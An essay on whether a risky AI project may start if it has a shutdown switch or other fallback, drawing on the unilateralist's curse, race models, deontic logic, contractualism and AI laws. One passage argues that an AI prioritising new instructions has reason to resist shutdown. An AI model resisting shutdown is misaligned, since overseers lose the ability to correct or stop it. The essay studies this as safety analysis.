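If ten developers can each start a risky AI project alone, one who is too confident can start it even if the other nine are cautious. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever several people can each do something alone that affects everyone, even if they all mean well and their judgements are right on average. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting.

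Fallbacks make the curse more likely to apply. With the stakes in the main example, ten careful developers who were 90% sure of their targets would all see that starting without a fallback was a bad idea. It is much harder to judge whether a particular fallback catches more than 92% of bad outcomes, so their opinions will fall on both sides of that threshold. If the true rate is 85%, each developer who believes it is above 92% starts a project worth −70. To keep the chance that at least one of the ten wrongly starts to 10%, each could be wrong only about 1% of the time.

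The developers' errors may not be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven ways in which different safety techniques might all fail for the same reason, such as the possibility that checking an AI's work isn't much easier than doing it. If all ten developers make the same mistake or none does, the chance that anyone starts falls from 65% to 10%, but then all ten start, so the expected number of wrongful starts is still one. When a single disaster is enough to ruin everything, shared errors are less dangerous than independent ones, but they are a serious problem for anyone counting on one fallback to work when another fails.

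Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group in some way. If a project could start only when at least six of the ten developers judged its fallback good enough, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrongful start would be about 1 in 7,000. If they all shared the same errors, it would still be 10%, so a vote helps only to the extent that the developers make different errors. A vote also requires each developer to accept being outvoted, which is hard to arrange among competitors.

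### Racing with a safety net

Competition changes how careful each developer is, as well as whether it starts. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would turn out well. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI turns out well, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI turns out well, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures how much the team minds losing.

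Take two teams, and suppose both know that the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level at least d below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower gets (1 − e)s by letting it win and almost s − d by undercutting it. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above

s = d/e

without tempting the follower to undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.4, that limit is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% even if the leader is as careful as it can afford to be.

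Their model has no fallback. Suppose both teams get one that catches some failures and repairs them, so that the winner keeps its prize. Undercutting the leader on safety is now less risky for the follower, because the fallback repairs some of the extra failures. With a catch rate of 0.2, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.25 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, which is higher than with no fallback.

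A strong fallback makes disaster less likely, even though the leader takes more risk. If the fallback catches 90% of failures, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. The leader has no reason to go lower, because a follower with no safety at all could then only draw level. The chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. It would have been 5% if the leader had stayed as careful as before, so the added risk cancels some of the fallback's benefit, but most of it remains. In this example, the fallback reduces the chance of disaster if it catches more than 37.5% of failures.

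Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Surprisingly, it can also increase when teams know more about each other's progress. The model is crude because it assumes a single winner and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers can also share safety work or agree on rules, and they may care about disaster for reasons beyond losing the prize. But the model shows that teams can respond to a fallback by taking more risk even when they all understand the fallback correctly.

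### Someone else will start

The strongest case for starting also depends on rivals. If you hold back, someone else may launch a similar project with a worse fallback, so not starting carries risk too.

Suppose a rival will start with probability 0.5 and has a fallback with a catch rate of 0.8. Let L be the expected loss from a project without a fallback. If you abstain, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2L, or 0.10L. Your fallback has a catch rate of 0.95, so your project would add an expected loss of 0.05L. Whether you should start depends on how the rival reacts.

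| What you do | Rival's chance of starting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0.50 | 0.10L |
| Start, and the rival gives up | 0 | 0.05L |
| Start, and the rival's chance halves | 0.25 | 0.10L |
| Start, and the rival takes no notice | 0.50 | 0.15L |
| Start, and the rival hurries | 0.75 | 0.20L |

Starting halves the expected loss if it stops the rival. If it only halves the rival's chance of starting, the expected loss stays the same, and any smaller reduction increases it. (The table adds the two risks, which slightly overstates the total if one disaster would leave nothing for a second to destroy.) Including the benefits of a good outcome would favour starting, especially if the rival would have used the technology badly.

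So the argument from rivals holds only if your project replaces theirs instead of joining it. OpenAI and Anthropic both joined their rivals. In a May 2015 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Google and OpenAI both carried on. The newcomers may have made the other companies more careful, but nobody knows how those companies would have behaved without them.

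Both sides can also make this argument. Suppose two developers each have a fallback that actually catches 85% of bad outcomes. Each believes that its own catches 95% and the other's catches 80%, and each expects the other to give up once it has started. Both then start, and the expected loss is 0.30L, compared with zero if neither had started.

Even a developer who is right about all the numbers has options besides starting. If it can halve the rival's chance of starting without starting its own project, say through regulation or an agreement, the expected loss is 0.05L, the same as if it had started and driven the rival out completely.

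You could also give the rival your fallback. If the rival still starts with probability 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05L, or 0.025L, which is lower than in every row of the table. But a better fallback might encourage the rival to start. If it makes the rival certain to start, the expected loss is again 0.05L, which is still half the expected loss if you abstain and keep the fallback to yourself.

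Winning the race may not remove the pressure to launch early either, because people may still compete for control of the launch when no rival laboratory is left. Cederborg imagines a limited AI that has shut down every unauthorised project. A two-thirds vote of a global electorate can order the launch of a far more powerful AI with a goal drawn from humanity as a whole. Most voters like the current proposal and would prefer to study it first, but a minority with a different proposal is steadily gaining followers. The majority must act soon or lose its chance for good, so it may launch before anyone finds the flaw in its proposal. He describes a similar problem if the United Nations Security Council were in charge, since supporters of a launch who lost control of any one of the five governments with a veto could be blocked indefinitely.

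### The best workable design

A commenter on one of Cederborg's essays suggested, roughly, that if nobody can wait for a perfect fallback, developers should use the best one they can get. The commenter thought the first powerful systems would probably follow instructions and accept correction, because such systems are easier to build than an AI with humanity's values and because developers would rather have an AI that serves their own goals. The commenter concluded that people should study that kind of design first.

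The commenter didn't claim that this was safe, and doubted that anyone could rely on such an AI to align a stronger one. But the commenter thought it was far too late to look only for perfectly reliable solutions. Demanding provable safety might keep researchers from working on whatever has the best chance within developers' economic and political limits.

For example, suppose one fallback catches 99% of bad outcomes but is so expensive that only 10% of developers would use it, while a cheaper one catches 80% and 90% would use it. Across all projects, the first catches about 10% of bad outcomes and the second catches 72%. The cheaper fallback therefore leaves fewer bad outcomes uncaught, unless it makes projects more than about three times as likely to start as the expensive one does.

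*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies the same reasoning to an extreme case, a rule against building AI more capable than that of 2010. Following the rule would be safe, but the paper rejects it as a safety proposal because too many people would benefit from ignoring it.

The commenter also found a flaw in the favoured design. An AI that follows instructions has to put new instructions ahead of old ones, or it would ignore new ones once it had a task. But an AI whose first priority is to receive new instructions has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it would receive none after that. The priority meant to make the best workable design correctable may therefore lead it to resist shutdown.

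Cederborg replied that he tries to prove particular plans unsafe and wasn't asking for proof of safety. He compared this to locating one landmine on a path, which is useful even if others remain. He agreed that designs which follow instructions deserve study, and he didn't claim to know how researchers should divide their time. But he argued that an obedient AI wouldn't make his own research unnecessary, because it couldn't choose a later AI's target on its owners' behalf. It would first need a standard for choosing, and a flaw in that standard would look correct to it.

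This answers the charge of perfectionism as far as research is concerned. Research that identifies dangers is worth doing however good the fallback is. Cederborg compares the two to a map of landmines and a set of brakes, and argues that neither can replace the other. But this doesn't settle what to do when time for research runs out. Developers who have checked their plan against the known dangers, found none that apply, and can see a rival starting with a worse fallback still have to decide whether to start.

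## Whether starting is permissible

The expected value of an AI project doesn't determine whether its builders may start it. If a stranger takes your savings without asking and bets them at very favourable odds, the bet has a positive expected value for you, but he still had no right to place it. People may also often do less than the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the example of telling someone that they can skip a meeting although they ought to attend. To decide whether the builders may start, we therefore also need a principle about which risks people may take.

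### The argument that no fallback is enough

Cederborg's argument about bad targets runs roughly as follows:

1. The project has a bad target, so hitting it would be worse than never starting.
2. A careful person can't rule out that the project will hit its target.
3. No fallback is guaranteed to work.
4. So whatever fallback the builders add, the bad outcome might still happen.
5. So no fallback makes it acceptable to start.

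The first three steps support the fourth, but the fifth needs a further premise about which risks are acceptable, and Cederborg doesn't state one.

A rule against ever taking any chance of a terrible outcome would forbid starting a risky AI project, but it would also forbid almost everything else. Driving to the shops might kill a pedestrian, and prescribing a common medicine might kill a patient with an unknown allergy. Philosophers who study risk call this the problem of paralysis. Doing nothing can also break the rule. A doctor who drives to an emergency might hit someone on the way, but if she stays at home, the patient might die. The rule forbids both, which conflicts with the principle, usually credited to Kant, that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do.

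Restricting the premise to outcomes far worse than an ordinary death doesn't help much, because waiting might let a rival launch something terrible, and even research on alignment targets might help somebody hit a bad one. We could instead allow very small risks, say below one in a million. That avoids forbidding every option, but it concedes that a fallback can make starting permissible, since a good enough one could bring a project's risk under the limit.

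Cederborg sometimes seems to have a more moderate premise in mind, perhaps that builders may start only if they can show that the risk is small enough. He says it would take an extraordinarily solid argument to show that a careful project is very unlikely to end in the full version of its bad target. This premise would rule out any fallback whose reliability nobody can verify, which may be all of them at present. But better evidence could make a fallback acceptable, so the premise can't support the claim that no fallback will ever be enough.

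The best version of the argument uses another of his claims, that a project with a bad target puts everyone in unnecessary danger. Driving is risky, but it gets people where they need to go. Bill's project has no such benefit, because success would be a disaster and a successful stop would only return everyone to where they began. The premise can then be that it is wrong to expose other people to serious danger for nothing. Almost everyone accepts this, and it doesn't rule out driving or practicing medicine. It also makes the third step nearly unnecessary, because Bill would gain nothing even if the button worked perfectly.

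This answers the paralysis objection for Bill. But whether the danger is for nothing depends on whether the target is bad, and builders who reasonably think their target is good won't believe the danger is for nothing.

### Wrong in fact and wrong on the evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of obligation. Objective obligations depend on all the morally relevant facts, including those the person doesn't know. Subjective obligations depend on what she believes, or on what her evidence supports. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy violates an objective obligation, even though her evidence supports prescribing it.

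The table applies this to the builders in the main example, who are 90% confident in their target. Their evidence is judged by expected value, on the assumption that their confidence is reasonable.

| Project | Starting, in fact | Starting, on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bill's | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bad target, 95% fallback | Wrong | Acceptable (+30) |
| Good target, 95% fallback | Acceptable | Acceptable (+30) |
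| Good target, 90% fallback | Acceptable | Wrong (−20) |

The builders in the last row do no harm, but they take a risk that their evidence doesn't justify. Bill is sincere but wrong on the evidence, because he has failed to see the overwhelming case against his target.

Cederborg says that builders with a bad target were wrong to start, even though they thought the target might be good. He is right about the second row in the factual sense. But builders can't act on a fact they don't have, and an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson suggests that they shouldn't try. A doctor has three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A would partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug in the factual sense.

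Studying a target before launch is often like choosing drug A. The builders know that another option would be better, either starting now if the target is good or dropping it at once if it is bad. Studying first may still be the right choice when they don't know which.

If the builders' belief is reasonable, then on their evidence they aren't risking lives for nothing, because the risk brings a large chance of a good outcome. But the belief has to be reasonable as well as sincere, and builders who could have found a flaw in a few months but never looked can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody had told them. The flaw in the parliamentary proposal went unnoticed for about seven years, so the absence of known flaws isn't strong evidence that none exist unless people have searched hard.

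The factual verdict is still useful to a critic. A critic who finds the flaw can show it to the builders, and starting then becomes wrong on their evidence too. They can't answer by pointing to an off switch, because they have lost their reason for taking the risk.

### Duties that arise from breaking a duty

Requiring builders to install a shutdown switch doesn't imply that they may start the project, though some people worry that it does. Logicians have studied why the implication fails.

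A contrary-to-duty obligation is what someone ought to do if they have done, or will do, something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives an example: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise. People sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next matters. But the duty to apologise doesn't make it any more acceptable to hurt a friend.

These duties are surprisingly hard to express in formal logic. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man named Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go. These four statements seem perfectly consistent. Here is a similar set about an AI project, in which installing a switch would be a waste of money if the project never ran:

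- The builders ought not to start.
- It ought to be that if they don't start, they don't install a switch.
- If they start, they ought to install a switch.
- They start.

Write O for "it ought to be that", s for "they start" and w for "they install a switch". The most direct translation is

O(¬s),  O(¬s → ¬w),  s → O(w),  s.

The first two formulas imply O(¬w), that the builders ought not to install a switch. The last two imply O(w), that they ought to. Standard deontic logic, the basic formal theory of obligation, doesn't allow both. Writing the third statement as O(s → w) removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty, because O(¬s) already implies every statement of that form, including that if the builders start, they ought to destroy every switch they have.

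James Forrester made the problem worse in 1984 with an example about murder. Robinson's *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (2010) restates its two rules: Smith must not murder Jones, and if he does murder him, he must do it gently. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. Then it seems he ought to murder him gently. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so it seems Smith ought to murder Jones.

The same reasoning would turn a safety requirement into a justification for starting. The requirement is that if the builders start, they ought to start with a shutdown switch. Given that they do start, it would follow that they ought to start with a switch. Starting with a switch involves starting, so it would also follow that they ought to start.

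Many logicians avoid this conclusion by treating the duty as a comparison between options. In the main example, not starting is worth 0, starting with the 90% fallback is worth −20, and starting with no fallback is worth −910. Not starting is best, so the builders ought not to start. Starting with the fallback is better than starting without it, so if they start, they ought to have it. Both statements come from the same ranking, and the second doesn't affect the first because it only compares ways of starting.

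On this approach, the duty "if you start the project, install a switch" becomes unconditional only when it is settled that the project will start. While the builders can still call off the project, they have a duty to do so, and they must install a switch only if they don't. Other people may be unable to prevent the start. For them, the start is settled, and they have good reason to help build the best switch they can.

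Starting a project doesn't cancel the duty not to start it. Builders who were wrong to start can usually still stop at once, which is often better than continuing with an excellent shutdown switch. They may also owe something to the people they put at risk, even if nothing went wrong.

### A builder who could stop but would not

A different problem arises when starting would be fine if the builders obeyed the alarm, but they wouldn't. Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrated this in 1986 with Professor Procrastinate, a case adapted from an earlier one by the philosopher Holly Smith. The professor is the best person to review a book. The best outcome is for the professor to accept and write the review, and the worst is for the professor to accept and never write it, because then nobody else will. The professor could write it but would in fact keep putting it off. Should the professor accept?

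Consider the director of an AI company with the 95% fallback. If she starts and obeys every alarm, the project is worth +30. If she doesn't start, the value is 0. If she starts and ignores the alarms, it is worth −911. She is able to obey, but when the time came she would decide that too much money was at stake. (Whether real developers obey their alarms is a separate matter.)

Possibilists hold that people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them, so the director ought to start, and to stop if an alarm sounds. Actualists hold that people ought to do what would turn out best given how they would behave afterwards, so she ought not to start.

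The main objection to possibilism is that following its first instruction can lead to the worst outcome. It tells the director to start even though everyone, including her, can predict that she will ignore the alarms. A friend who knew this would surely advise her not to start. Possibilists reply that she has a duty to start and obey the alarms, and also a "contrary-to-duty" obligation not to start if she isn't going to obey them. They also say that good advice needn't be true. Fred Feldman imagined a contrary child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

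Actualism has the opposite problem, because it can let people use their own faults as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but under actualism he should kill one. A developer could argue in the same way that it must release a dangerous model now because otherwise it would release a worse one next year, when obviously it should release neither.

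This objection is much weaker in the director's case. Under actualism, the professor doesn't have to write a helpful review, which seems too easy on a lazy person. The director is excused only from starting a dangerous project, and she still has to accept what she loses by not starting it.

Jackson and Pargetter think the answer depends on which options we compare. The director ought to start and obey if we compare whole courses of action, but she ought not to start if we compare only starting and not starting. They accept both claims, so they reject the natural principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The director can still do everything their view requires by starting and obeying, because the claim that she ought not to start would be false if she were going to obey.

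A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the regulator can only approve or refuse and can't make the director's later choice for her. If the director would ignore the alarm, approving leads to −911 and refusing leads to 0, so possibilists and actualists should both tell the regulator to refuse.

The two sides also differ over whether the director must do anything about her own unreliability. Suppose she could hand the switch today, with no downside, to an independent body that would obey every alarm. Possibilism allows her to keep the switch because she could obey every alarm herself with equally good results, even though we know she wouldn't. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson (2019) raised this objection with the example of Apathetic Andy, who will give to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead.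 The objection seems especially serious for AI fallbacks, since possibilism would excuse developers from making promises they can't later break.

Actualism requires her to hand over the switch if she starts. Once she has handed it over, the outcome that would follow from starting is also the best that could follow, so actualism and possibilism both permit her to start.

Both theories usually assume that there is a fact about what the director would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that the future is open until a free person chooses. If all we have is a probability w that she would obey, and she would otherwise ignore every alarm, the expected value of starting is

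30w − 911(1 − w).

This is positive only if w exceeds about 0.968. Few people could be that confident about a decision they will make years from now under great pressure, which is a good reason to settle it in advance.

### People who have no say

The six men in the 2006 drug trial had agreed to take part, but most people whom a powerful AI could harm will never be asked, and they can't opt out by staying away from it. Requiring everyone's consent would bring back the paralysis problem, since one refusal among billions would stop any project. A vote avoids this, but a majority can vote for a risk that falls mainly on other people.

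A member of the public may have no control over the switch but still share equally in a good outcome and suffer equally in a bad one. If the builders have the 95% fallback and obey it, starting is worth +30 to her, as it is to everyone else. That changes if the people who control the switch don't notice or care about what would harm her.

Suppose she belongs to a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Half of the possible bad targets would hurt everybody, while the other half would hurt only this minority and benefit everyone else as much as a good target. The switch holders catch 95% of the first kind but only 20% of the second, because the forecast looks fine to them. For her, the catch rate is 57.5%, and starting is worth

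81 − 425 − 1 = −345.

It is worth about +59 to someone in the majority, because they lose only if the first kind gets through and gain from the second. The average over the whole population is about +19.

If permission depends only on total expected value, the builders may start the project. Every person counts equally in that calculation, but many modest gains can together outweigh the danger to the person at risk. A majority vote would also allow the project.

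The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. On its own, this right would rule out too many ordinary activities, so he allows exposing a person to a risk if this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because people who endanger others by driving also benefit when others drive, as long as the rules share the risks fairly. The AI project fails because it works to the disadvantage of the person exposed and gives her nothing in return. Even the project worth +30 to everyone might fail if a few people kept most of the gains and all of the control.

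Contractualists ask whether we could justify an action to each person it affects, instead of adding up gains and losses. They disagree about how to treat risk. Some judge a person's complaint by the harm she would suffer if the worst happened, however unlikely. That test would rule out the AI project, but it would also rule out air travel, because some planes will crash. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should judge the complaint by her prospects before we act.

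Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand would probably die with the second vaccine, but nobody knows which ones, and beforehand every child has better prospects with it. Frick thinks we may use it. If we knew in advance which thousand would die, we couldn't justify it to them.

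On Frick's view, the builders could justify the equal version of the project to everyone if the only alternative is not to start. They couldn't justify the unequal version to the woman in the minority. She stands to lose 345 if the project starts, while nobody else stands to lose more than 59 if it doesn't. She also knows beforehand that she is one of the people at special risk. The heretics under the parliamentary proposal would have been in a similar position.

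Frick adds that when people carry out a plan in stages, each later choice must also be justifiable to everyone at the time. A plan to start now and decide later whether to obey the alarm can fail this test. After an alarm, the target is about 51% likely to be bad, and telling the people at risk that their chances had looked good at the start would not justify carrying on.

Changing who controls the switch could make the project fairer. If the minority chose a second judge, and the two judges together caught 95% of both kinds of bad target without raising more false alarms, starting would be worth +30 to the woman again. Its value to the majority would fall from about +59 to about +55, because they would lose most of their gains at her expense.

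Cederborg also takes the standpoint of one person who gets no special treatment, and asks what features a target must have for it to be rational for her to support the project, assuming as little as possible about her. One necessary feature, he thinks, is that she has real influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He doesn't claim that this is enough, but in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* he doubts that a judge could make up for the lack of it. His approach is close to contractualism, but contractualists also ask how her complaint compares with other people's.

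### What laws and companies require

California came close to making an off switch a legal condition for starting. Under SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, a developer could not have begun training one of the largest and most expensive models without the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

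The bill therefore required developers to be able to shut a model down, but even a developer with a perfect switch couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

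Later state laws left out the shutdown requirement. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which WXXI News reports will take effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require a shutdown mechanism either.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which are classed mainly by use and include many used in hiring and credit scoring. The overseer must be able to intervene or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must come to rest in a safe state, which implies that stopping can itself be dangerous. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December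 2027 for systems classed by use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

A stop function is again necessary but not sufficient, because the provider must also reduce the other risks to an acceptable level. Article 5 of the same Act comes closer to Cederborg's position. It bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour and they suffer unjustified treatment as a result. Adding a stop button doesn't make a banned use lawful, because the legislators decided that some aims were bad enough to forbid regardless of safeguards. They could do this only for aims whose faults they already understood.

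OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would require developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular purpose. A shutdown mechanism could be part of the evidence, but the developer would also have to show that the mechanism would probably work and that the remaining danger was acceptable. A shutdown mechanism might not be necessary if the rest of the case were strong enough.

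A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the moderate version of Cederborg's argument does. But it can show that a system will probably do what its builders intend without showing that they intend something good. To protect against a bad target, the safety case would have to justify the target as well as the shutdown mechanism, and someone who didn't share the builders' assumptions would have to judge it.
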